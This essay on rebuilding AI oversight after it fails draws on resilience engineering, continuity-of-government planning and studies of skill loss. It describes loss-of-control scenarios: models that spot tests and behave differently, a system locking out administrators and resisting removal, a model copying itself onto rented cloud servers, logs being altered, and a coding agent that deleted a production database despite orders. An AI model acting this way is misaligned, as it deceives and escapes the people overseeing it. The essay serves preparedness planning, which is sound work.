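# Designing AI governance to recover after oversight fails

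## What it means for AI oversight to fail and recover

AI oversight is the ability of people and institutions to know what an AI system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. The overseer may be a radiologist who checks a scan-reading program, a safety team inside an AI company, or a national regulator. Most work on oversight aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. A smaller and newer body of work addresses how to restore oversight after it has broken down.

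The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand and monitor it, decide against using it or override its output, and intervene or stop it safely.

### Knowing, deciding and acting

Those requirements come down to the ability to know, decide and act. Knowing means having reliable evidence of what the system does. Deciding means having someone with the authority to judge that evidence and give an order. Acting means having a working way to carry out the order.

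Other authors divide the subject differently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring and intervening, and adds that intervention requires both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, uses four headings: the technical means of stopping, the authority to stop, the evidence that justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts. Deciding should be treated separately because authority can be missing even when the evidence and the technical means of stopping are present.

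An overseer can lose knowledge of a system while keeping authority over it, as happened in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*. Judges in the state used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the program's method because the vendor kept it as a trade secret, but the court still required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). Forcing the vendor to disclose the method would have given the court the knowledge it lacked. Rost argues that disclosure is no longer enough for the most advanced models, because some of them detect tests and behave differently during them, so an overseer with full access to a model's internals may still not know how it behaves in use.

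In many of the cases Perez studied, nobody had clear authority to intervene. Two language models from different companies coded some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, under rules that Perez fixed in advance. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that Perez kept, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was usually a practical way to intervene but nobody with clear authority to use it. With vehicles and robots, the technical means of stopping the system was usually missing. A database of harms is a poor guide to how often oversight works, since problems caught early are less likely to enter it, but it is better evidence that a lack of authority and a lack of technical means occur separately.

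Governments can have the same gap. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports a September 2025 finding by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that the UK government lacks the powers it would need to step in during a crisis. Officials without those powers might understand an AI emergency well and know which company could end it, but be unable to order the company to do so.

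Organisations tend to lose the ability to act when their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through tools such as browsers and code, start dealing with agents that belong to someone else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, traces how an organisation loses control step by step. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents can halt all of them. If it then sends an agent into a marketplace shared with other firms, it may see trouble and decide to end the dealings, but it can switch off only its own agent. An organisation can also still be able to act when it doesn't know the source of a problem. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stopped an intrusion without knowing that it came from agents OpenAI was testing.

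Having the formal ability to intervene is not enough. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026 that led to a man's death ten days later. The man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The danger was visible and anyone was free to press the marked stop button beside them, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived.

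People who review AI output can be just as ineffective for less visible reasons. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. Organisations now tend to treat a reviewer's presence as proof of control, and the paper proposes testing what reviewers can do instead.

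Oversight fails when one or more of the three abilities is lost in practice, whether or not harm has followed. A hospital has lost its oversight if staff approve every AI-written report because they have only a few seconds to review each one, even if every report so far has been correct.

### Restoring the service, repairing the harm, restoring oversight

"Recovery" after an AI failure can mean quite different tasks. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a hospital tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans, with a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for decline in the tool's accuracy. Suppose an update makes the tool miss some bleeds, and neither the radiologist nor the safety officer notices for a month.

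The vendor can restore the service in an afternoon by reinstalling the old version. To repair the harm, the hospital then has to re-read a month of scans and call patients in. Neither job explains why two overseers missed the fault. To restore oversight, the hospital must find out what they lacked (perhaps a sample of scans that people read without the tool, or the authority to suspend it), provide it, and check that they would now catch a similar fault.

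Each of these jobs can be finished without the others. *AI Debris* (2026) treats the withdrawal of a failed system as a separate stage of governance, because corrupted data, staff habits and gaps in service remain after the system is shut down. A service can also return while oversight stays unsettled. Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model on July 1, 2026, nineteen days after a US government directive led the company to withdraw it, although the two still disagreed over who should have the power to stop a model. Oversight can also recover even if the service never returns. After a failure, the pressure to restore the service is likely to be stronger than the pressure to repair oversight, because customers complain about an outage, but there may be no complaints about an overseer who has stopped seeing problems.

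Recovery here means getting oversight to work again after it has failed. A running AI service does not prove that its oversight has recovered.

### The emphasis on prevention

Current AI governance focuses mostly on preventing failures. One tool is testing models before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute does with advanced models. By May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in giving the US government early access to their models under voluntary agreements. Another tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or pause. In September 2026, as Perez recounts, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for evaluators who work inside the AI companies and for shared checkpoints tied to what models can do. The leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the plan that same day. *AI Deployment Authorisation*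 (2026) goes further and proposes licensing, under which a high-risk system could operate only while it holds a certificate, which regulators could suspend after an incident. The US government has so far declined to adopt licensing, and Executive Order 14,409, of June 2026, expressly creates no mandatory licence for new models.

Much less exists for the period after a failure. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system, but none fully specifies when operation may resume. Research priorities have a similar slant. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international list of priorities from July 2026, has four parts. Three deal with assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them, while incident response falls under the remaining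 part, on the resilience of society.

Putting prevention first makes sense because it avoids the need for repair, and some harms can't be repaired. People disagree about whether serious accidents are inevitable in systems this complex, but a recovery plan is worth having even if they are only possible.

Other fields have planned for breakdown for decades. Two of them supply most of the ideas that AI governance can borrow.

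### Resilience engineering

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how organisations keep working during disturbances. In *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, Hollnagel (2010) defines resilience as a system or organisation's ability to adjust how it functions before, during or after a disturbance, so it can sustain required operations under both expected and unexpected conditions. Hollnagel breaks this into four abilities, which the hospital with the scan-reading tool can illustrate.

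To *anticipate* is to consider developments beyond the range of current operations. The hospital might ask what it would do if the vendor replaced the underlying model or went out of business. To *monitor* is to watch for changes that could soon affect its work. Hollnagel insists that monitoring use leading indicators, which are signs that come before an event, so a rise in disagreements between the tool and the radiologists is more useful than a count of injured patients. To *respond*, the hospital must detect that something has happened, recognise that it is serious enough to need a response, know what to do and have the resources to do it. To *learn* is to change behaviour as a result of experience, so filing an incident report and carrying on as before would not count as learning.

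Hollnagel notes that learning requires frequent opportunities, similar events, and some way to confirm that people have learned the right thing, which is why people learn so little from rare events. Severe oversight failures are rare and may differ from one another, so an overseer has to learn from near misses and from days when things went well.

The right balance depends on the organisation. A fire brigade needs to be able to respond more than to anticipate; a sales organisation may need both equally. In Hollnagel's experience, all organisations put some effort into responding, but very few put serious effort into anticipating. AI governance looks closer to the reverse. It has invested heavily in anticipating, but *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, found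 no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response.

*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) records objections that resilience engineering misdescribes ordinary safety management and that it adds little to older work on high-reliability organisations. The four abilities remain a usable checklist even if both objections are right. A more important problem for AI is that Hollnagel's definition concerns "required operations", which an AI company could read as keeping its product online, whereas the operation to sustain here is oversight.

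David Woods, another founder of the field, found that people use the word "resilience" for four different concepts (Woods, 2015). The table describes each concept, with one example from a hospital emergency department and one from AI oversight.

| Concept | Meaning | Emergency department | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to the earlier state after a shock | Normal care resumes after a power cut | A regulator gets its monitoring tools back after an outage |
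| Robustness | Absorbing a wider range of disturbances | A generator keeps the equipment running | A second monitoring tool, from another supplier, covers for the first |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching beyond normal limits when a surprise exceeds them | After a mass-casualty event, staff bring in people from other wards and change priorities | Investigators from another agency review the system's actions by hand |
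| Sustained adaptability | Keeping the capacity to adapt as conditions change over years | The department revises its staffing and drills as its patients change | The overseer retrains staff and replaces tools as models change |

An overseer that aims only to rebound will rebuild the arrangement that has just failed. Robustness helps against the disturbances that designers anticipated. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) addresses unexpected disturbances. A brittle system performs well up to its limits and then collapses quickly. The warning sign is saturation, when current demands leave no capacity to respond to the next event. Reid and colleagues see the same danger in large groups of AI agents, where oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

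In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods adds that the capacity to adapt has to exist before the surprise that requires it. US space shuttle controllers became skilled at handling anomalies while expecting the next one to match nothing they had rehearsed. Companies that run large web services learned something similar from frequent outages. Woods also lists the reasons organisations give for not funding this capacity: failures are rare, prevention is improving, and the failures that do occur are the fault of people who ignored the rules. Anyone who has argued for recovery planning in AI will recognise the first two.

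Most of this evidence comes from case studies in hospitals, spaceflight and computing, where the equipment does not work against the people running it. Perez points out that a capable AI agent can work against them. It may get around an attempt to stop it, or corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. So lessons about surprise should carry over to AI better than lessons about trusting one's instruments.

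### Continuity of government

Continuity of government is the practice of planning how a state will keep governing after a catastrophe. It took its modern form in the Cold War, when a nuclear strike could have killed a country's leaders and destroyed its capital within an hour. Planners decided in advance which functions had to continue, who would take over if office-holders were dead or unreachable, where they would work and how normal government would return. Denmark built two bunker complexes and planned to put half the government in each, so that the loss of one would not end the state. The practice continued after the Cold War. The United States activated its continuity plan after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and New Zealand has plans to move Parliament from Wellington to a naval base in Auckland after a major earthquake.

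Continuity planning suits AI oversight well because it treats the loss of the decision-maker as an event to plan for. Unlike a bomb, however, a failed AI system may have written the reports that the replacement overseer receives, so those reports could be false. Continuity planning also depends on prepared roles and procedures, and Woods warns that heavy pressure to follow the plan weakens people's initiative when events depart from it. Oversight therefore needs fixed rules about who is in charge, but the person in charge needs some freedom to decide what to do.

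### A young literature

Writing on how to apply this to AI is recent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a new field in which most of the directly relevant work had appeared within the previous year. RAND published a report by Somani and colleagues in July 2025, and Apollo Research, an AI safety laboratory, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* that November.

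These plans mostly address loss of control, which is narrower than oversight failure. Gruetzemacher uses the definition from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The hospital with the hurried reviewers is far from that point. Plans for loss of control still help with ordinary oversight failures because they separate steps that are easy to conflate. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, containment stops the incident, neutralisation removes the threat, and only then can responders safely relax the containment.

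"Recovery" in this literature often means something other than restoring oversight. Gruetzemacher uses it chiefly for repairing damage to society, including damage from emergency measures such as shutting down networks or power. *ARC-2*, a November 2026 proposal, uses it for the staged process by which a suspended AI system regains permission to operate. Engineers could rebuild a power grid, and an operator could regain permission to run its system, while the oversight body that missed the original failure remained unable to detect the next one.

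A little evidence suggests that better design would help such a body. Rost rated six existing arrangements, from the rules on sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, on six requirements of legitimate authority. The quality of institutional design seemed to matter more for the capacity to correct AI systems and withstand stress than for public justification or people's power to contest decisions. The ratings are one analyst's judgement of six cases, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

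## Choosing which failures to plan for and which functions must survive

An oversight body cannot prepare for every failure, so its designers have to decide early which failures to plan for and which of the body's tasks must continue through them. AI researchers have written mostly about the failures, while continuity planners in government have concentrated on the tasks.

### Sorting failures by how hard they are to recover from

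In Apollo Research's playbook, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) place loss-of-control events on two scales. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up, so persistence does not include how hard the damage is to repair.

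The scales have three grades. A *deviation* does some harm but is easy to contain. One coding agent, for example, wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is total and permanent, as in human extinction. A deviation becomes bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage. The team took the $1 billion in losses at which a 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation.

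To place the literature on these scales, the team read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate their cost. Eight were bounded and four were strict. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the machines offline while the system resists removal.

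The team used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the graph effectively has only one dimension. This limits its use for recovery planning, because it can't distinguish a very damaging failure that ends within an hour from a milder one that lasts for years. The team acknowledges that the share of extinction scenarios may be inflated, because extinction is easier to price than most disasters.

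Strict loss of control leaves nobody able to carry out a recovery, and some people conclude that irreversible harm calls for prevention alone. Bounded loss of control needs an emergency plan. Stix and colleagues define deviations but then set them aside, because their subject is loss of control. An oversight body should include them, because most oversight failures are deviations or have not yet done any harm. Small cases are also worth watching because, according to the playbook, people can lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened, and a contained deviation may be an early sign.

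Gruetzemacher first considers whether responders could regain control, rather than how much damage a failure would do. If they couldn't, a response plan is useless by definition, and the effort should go into changing conditions in advance so that regaining control would be possible, even if it involved extreme losses. Planners do this by assuming that control has already been lost and listing what would have to remain true for people to get it back. For example, the list might require that robots stop working unless human-controlled equipment keeps renewing their permission to run, or that power stations keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass through a computer network. On this view, even the worst failures belong in a recovery plan, though all of the work on them happens beforehand.

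Where regaining control is possible, Gruetzemacher divides failures into adversarial and accidental. In an adversarial failure, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for structural reasons. For example, many systems may interact too fast for people to follow, or an organisation may have depended on AI for so long that its staff can no longer do the work. Adversarial failures call for deliberate escalation, and accidental ones for automatic circuit breakers.

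Gruetzemacher also grades incidents by how much infrastructure responders would have to restrict:

- Class 0 measures affect a single data centre at most.
- Class 1 measures restrict whole cloud regions or networks.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply.

The damage that justifies each class should be roughly as large as the damage the measures would themselves cause.

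Choosing between escalation and circuit breakers requires a diagnosis that responders may not have. Hugging Face had no diagnosis when it stopped the July 2026 intrusion. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and lists telling the two kinds of failure apart as unfinished work. Until then, a plan needs a default for undiagnosed failures. For measures that stay within one data centre, it seems safer to assume an adversary, because wrongly assuming one keeps the service down longer than necessary, while wrongly assuming an accident may lead responders to switch a hostile system back on. This reasoning doesn't apply to shutting down a power grid, because doing so on a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

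The two schemes disagree most about slow failures. Gruetzemacher counts a gradual loss of human skill and oversight as an accidental loss of control. Stix and colleagues' playbook leaves out gradual disempowerment because its outcome is too uncertain to estimate in dollars. The playbook's dollar threshold is useful for telling a finance ministry how large a failure is, but Gruetzemacher's categories are more useful for deciding what to build.

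Neither scheme records whether the overseer still works, so a planner should also note if a failure would leave it unable to know what is happening, decide what to do or act. Disaster planners already sort many emergencies by what people lose. Floods, wildfires and chemical spills can all make an office unusable, and the same plan, moving staff to another site, works for all three. In its *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) for federal departments, the US disaster agency FEMA recommends this approach particularly for unfamiliar threats.

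### How continuity planners identify essential functions

US continuity planning begins with eight National Essential Functions, the things the federal government must keep doing through any catastrophe:

1. Keep constitutional government working, including all three branches.
2. Provide visible leadership and keep the public's trust.
3. Defend the country against its enemies.
4. Maintain relations with other countries.
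5. Protect the homeland from threats and bring attackers to justice.
6. Respond to attacks and other disasters at home, and recover from them.
7. Protect the economy and confidence in the financial system.
8. Provide for the nation's health, safety and welfare.

The eight national functions are too general for officials to act on directly, so each agency works up from its own duties. Its staff list every major function, the law that requires it and what it produces. A function that could wait until the emergency is over is not essential, however important it may be in normal times. The agency's leaders approve the final list of essential functions. Any function that must run without a break to support a national function gets extra protection.

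Every essential function also gets a maximum tolerable downtime, which FEMA defines as the longest the function can be interrupted before the damage to the agency's mission becomes unacceptable. This limit ranges from less than an hour to days. Whatever the limits, agencies must be able to perform all their essential functions within 12 hours of activating the continuity plan and sustain them for at least 30 days.

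Those 12 hours start when someone activates the plan, which happens almost immediately after an earthquake. But an oversight failure can go unnoticed for weeks, as when the hospital missed bleeds for a month. An overseer could then meet the 12-hour rule and still exceed its outage limit many times over, so the time before anyone notices the failure has to count towards the limit.

Planners also set a recovery point for data, which is the moment before the disruption to which an agency can restore its records. They usually choose it based on how much recent work the agency can lose. An agency overseeing AI should instead base it on when the records were last trustworthy. Even a perfect backup from June is of little help if a system may have been altering its logs since March.

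After setting the limits, planners map what each function needs: leaders, staff, equipment, data, workplaces and money. They also list external dependencies, which are services from partners over whom the agency has no legal authority. They then score how badly each threat would affect the function, from 1 (work continues as normal) to 5 (the outage exceeds the limit). FEMA's suggested formula for the overall risk is:

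Risk = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

AI governance planners can borrow most of this method. FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) already adapts it for state governments, companies and charities. The US policy behind the circular is changing. The White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) refers to a newer national continuity policy than the one FEMA cites, and President Trump ordered a review of federal continuity policies in March 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). Listing functions and setting limits should still make sense whatever the review changes. The likelihood term in the formula is the hardest part to transfer, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how often advanced AI systems will escape control.

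### Planning by capability

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments ask which capabilities would help across many possible crises, instead of ranking crises by likelihood and preparing for the top few. It cites Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading a virus, which happened with Covid-19.

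The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks. Each class has three yes-or-no axes. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself. The three axes give eight combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one, choosing the most severe if several fit. This makes planners consider cases they might otherwise miss, as can happen when a planning set focuses on one kind of threat. In the US government's earlier set, 12 of the 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

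Next comes a list of capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". The team listed 65. Raters take one scenario and one capability at a time and find the earliest moment at which a well-meaning government would know that it should act and be able to reach the target. They then apply three yes-or-no gates:

- *Applicable*: the scenario creates a need for the capability.
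- *Deployable*: a competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation.
- *Necessary*: the response fails without it, because nothing else can take its place.

They also score effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. A capability that fails the "deployable" gate stays on the list, marked as something to build in advance.

Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, and a rater evaluates cutting off those computers as a response. The measure is applicable, and it scores 3 for effectiveness if the model has not spread further and 2 for side effects because other customers lose their service. It is deployable only if the government already has the legal power and knows whom to call. These ratings are illustrative and do not come from the study.

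A government then picks a decision rule that reflects its attitude to risk and calculates the share of scenarios in which each capability satisfies the rule.

| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | It is applicable, effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are at most 2 | Help in many futures without backfiring |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness is 3 and side effects are at most 2 | Change the outcome of the crisis |
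| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are 1 | Avoid harm to third parties |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and effectiveness is at least 2 | Leave no gap that would sink the response |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in existential scenarios | Insure against the worst |

In this scenario, cutting off the rented computers would pass the no-regret and decisive-only rules but fail the do-no-harm rule. Because the ratings stay separate, a government that changes its priorities can apply another rule without starting again.

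Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Twelve generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at 62 per cent, and concentration of power, at 57 per cent. It was 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do some of the work.

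Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of the rules. If this result holds, a government could start on both before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions satisfied in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a deployed system satisfied it in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability. Coordination helps in most crises but seldom ends one, so an oversight body that invested only in coordination could stop few of them.

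The most worrying result is that responding to loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. A government with 11 of those 12 might achieve little more than one with none. Even good preparation therefore looks fragile. If each of the 12 capabilities independently had a 90 per cent chance of working when needed, all 12 would work only about 28 per cent of the time (0.9¹²).

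However, twelve is the maximum, and the number varied as much within a class of threat as between classes. The rating rules also push the count up, because a capability is "necessary" if another indispensable measure depends on it. But 52 capabilities remain unrated, and some may also be indispensable.

The pilot is small, with no more than two ratings per capability, all made by members of the research team. The paper gives the size of the scenario library as 28 in one place and 29 in another. With 28 scenarios, the full grid would have 1,820 cells, each needing several judgements from several experts. Mengesha and colleagues say that they treat the results as tentative and offer them mainly to show what the method can do. They also acknowledge that leaving out likelihoods does not make the method neutral, since the types of scenario most common in the library will have the most weight in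 the results. It is plausible on other grounds that loss of control demands many capabilities at once, because someone has to detect it, trace it, order a stop and carry out the order, but the pilot's figure of twelve is too uncertain to use in a budget.

Mengesha and colleagues' method covers what a government should be able to do, but not when it should invest or how quickly each capability must be available. Outage limits can set how quickly. Continuity planners start with an agency's legal duties, while Mengesha and colleagues start with crises. An oversight body can use both approaches by drawing up its list of essential functions from its duties and then testing the list against varied scenarios.

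### A worked example

This example uses a hypothetical national body with a legal mandate to monitor advanced AI systems and order developers to restrict them. The numbers are illustrative.

The staff first take research, guidance for industry and the annual report off the list, because these can wait. Testing models before release can also wait if developers need the body's approval to release a model, because the release then waits too. Where developers don't need approval, as in the United States, each week without testing may put an unexamined model into public use. This imaginary country requires approval, so the staff take testing off the list as well, which leaves six functions.

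They set the limits by working back from a deadline. They assume that a model which has escaped onto rented computers could copy itself to a second provider within 12 hours, after which it would be much harder to stop. When everything is working, the body needs one hour to sort the incoming report, three to examine the evidence, one to decide and three to have the order carried out. These eight hours leave four to spare, so reporting must work again by hour 4, access to evidence by hour 5, decision-making by hour 8 and enforcement by hour 9. Warnings should go out with the order, so they have the same limit as enforcement.

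Preserving evidence has a different deadline. If developers delete their logs after 30 days, and a failure can take 20 days to notice, the body has 10 days to get the logs saved.

| Essential function | Illustrative outage limit | Can the body do it without the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Receive and sort incident reports | 4 hours | Partly: cloud companies, users and the public can also report |
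| Find out what the system is doing | 5 hours | No: the developer holds the logs and the model |
| Decide whether to restrict or stop it | 8 hours | Yes, if the law names who decides and who stands in |
| Make the order take effect | 9 hours | Partly: a cloud company may be able to cut the system off |
| Warn operators, other governments and the public | 9 hours | Yes, though with less technical detail |
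| Preserve evidence | 10 days | No: the developer controls how long the logs exist |

Four of the six functions depend on the developer, two of them completely. The body can make decisions on its own, but it relies on the developer for most of its information and much of its ability to act. It also needs the developer's help to find out what the system is doing, which is the function with the second-shortest time limit. If the developer takes two days to hand over its logs, the body must decide without them or miss the deadline. New reporting laws don't remove this problem. Mengesha and colleagues note that the rules in the EU and California are based on the assumption that whoever receives a report can trace the failure, contain it and repair the damage.

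For each external dependency, FEMA has planners record what the partner supplies, how long the agency can manage without it, whom to contact and what agreements exist. Planners must also tell the partner that an essential function relies on it, and they can ask whether it has its own continuity plan. These steps suit a power company, which has good reason to restore supply. An AI developer may be able to help but prefer not to, perhaps because of a lawsuit or because its managers think the oversight body is overreacting. The body therefore needs to plan for both cases. The developer's continuity plan covers times when it can't cooperate, but if it refuses, the body will need legal powers or another source of the same information.

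Testing the list against different scenarios reveals more dependencies. If the failure involves thousands of agents from a dozen companies, the body needs a dozen sets of logs by hour 5, and no single company can stop it. If a developer's own leaders are misusing the system to gain power, the body should expect no honest help from the developer, and every "partly" in the table depends on outsiders such as cloud companies. A body that planned only for the escaped model might arrange fast access to one company's logs, which would not be enough in either case.

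The limits also assume that a report arrives as soon as the model escapes. If the first report comes five hours later, the body will miss the 12-hour deadline by an hour even if nothing is broken. A four-hour limit on reporting also requires a qualified person on duty every night of the year. A small body may decide that it can't afford this and set the limit at 24 hours. It should then tell the ministers who set its budget, in writing, that it no longer expects to stop an escaped model before it spreads.

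## Keeping people, evidence and tools that do not depend on the failed system

The imaginary oversight body could decide on its own, but it relied on the developer for most of its evidence and much of its power to act. Such a body can reduce that reliance by building independent capacity, meaning people, tools, records and access that still work when nobody can trust the failed system or the usual overseer.

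Whether a resource is independent depends on which failure the planner has in mind. A copy of an agent's logs at a cloud company survives if the agent deletes its own files, but it is no help if an intruder also has the cloud company's passwords or if the company refuses to release it during a lawsuit. The body should therefore review its resources several times, assuming first that the AI system is hostile, then that the developer has stopped cooperating, and then that intruders control the body's own computers.

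Organisations usually lose their independent capacity gradually, through small savings, without deciding to give it up. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions. The firm can manage without the assistant as long as it keeps enough trained staff in its contact centre. But a reliable assistant makes the contact centre look wasteful, and each round of cuts leaves the firm more dependent on the AI. Managers cannot see this loss in the assistant's performance figures, which may be improving the whole time.

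### Whether skills fade when AI does the work

People count as independent capacity only if they can do the work without the system. Someone who could do it five years ago may not be able to now, so the body needs to know whether and how fast these skills fade.

The best-known evidence comes from an August 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies (camera inspections of the bowel) that 19 experienced endoscopists carried out without AI, some before their centres started using AI to point out possible growths and some after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats this as a signal that needs further research, because a before-and-after comparison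 leaves other explanations open.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at looking.

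A Norwegian trial found that neither experienced nor less experienced doctors were significantly worse at finding polyps after they stopped using AI than before they started. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the percentage of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the rates for the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

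This is better evidence than the Polish study, because the team planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors throughout. But it can't rule out a loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

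Evidence about people who are still learning is firmer because researchers have randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where both did the research, reports that the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. It also reports that the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and explaining errors, which people need to check AI-written code.

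Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Those who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent, but only two engineers worked this way. The engineers also took the quiz straight after the task, so their scores are weak evidence of what they knew a month later.

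*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 55 students, who were tested again later. On one task, the students without AI worked nearly twice as long. At the later test, 41 per cent of the AI group could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

Using AI seems to make people worse at working without it, but how much worse is less certain. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three, while the others solved 74 per cent. However, the team had excluded people who did badly on the early problems, and AI had helped some weak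 participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, the team screened everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had mainly asked the AI for hints did about as well as those who had never had it, but they chose to use it that way and may have differed in other respects.

Some studies even find a benefit from AI assistance. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17 per cent, while a version that gave hints caused no detectable loss. Fan concludes that no study yet supports a population-wide claim in either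 direction.

None of this research tested people who oversee AI systems. The closest case comes from radiotherapy, where *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that staff who planned treatments with AI showed signs of losing skill in manual planning and in checking plan quality. The evidence was informal and came from a workshop where the researchers asked a couple of planners to produce a plan from scratch. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed the same subject three times, reports falling confidence in checking AI answers, but confidence is a poor measure of skill.

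New staff are the greater concern for an oversight body. Experienced investigators may keep their skills for years, though nobody knows. Recruits who have only ever investigated with AI may never acquire those skills, and the body will find this out when the older staff retire. It can't reliably judge recruits' skills from the quality of their everyday work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI and differ in what they have learned. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they did afterwards without it.

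The simplest remedy is to check directly, and Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, suggest doing so by occasionally giving less experienced workers a task without AI. They also warn that a team in which every hard case goes to the same specialist looks well coordinated until that person is ill.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

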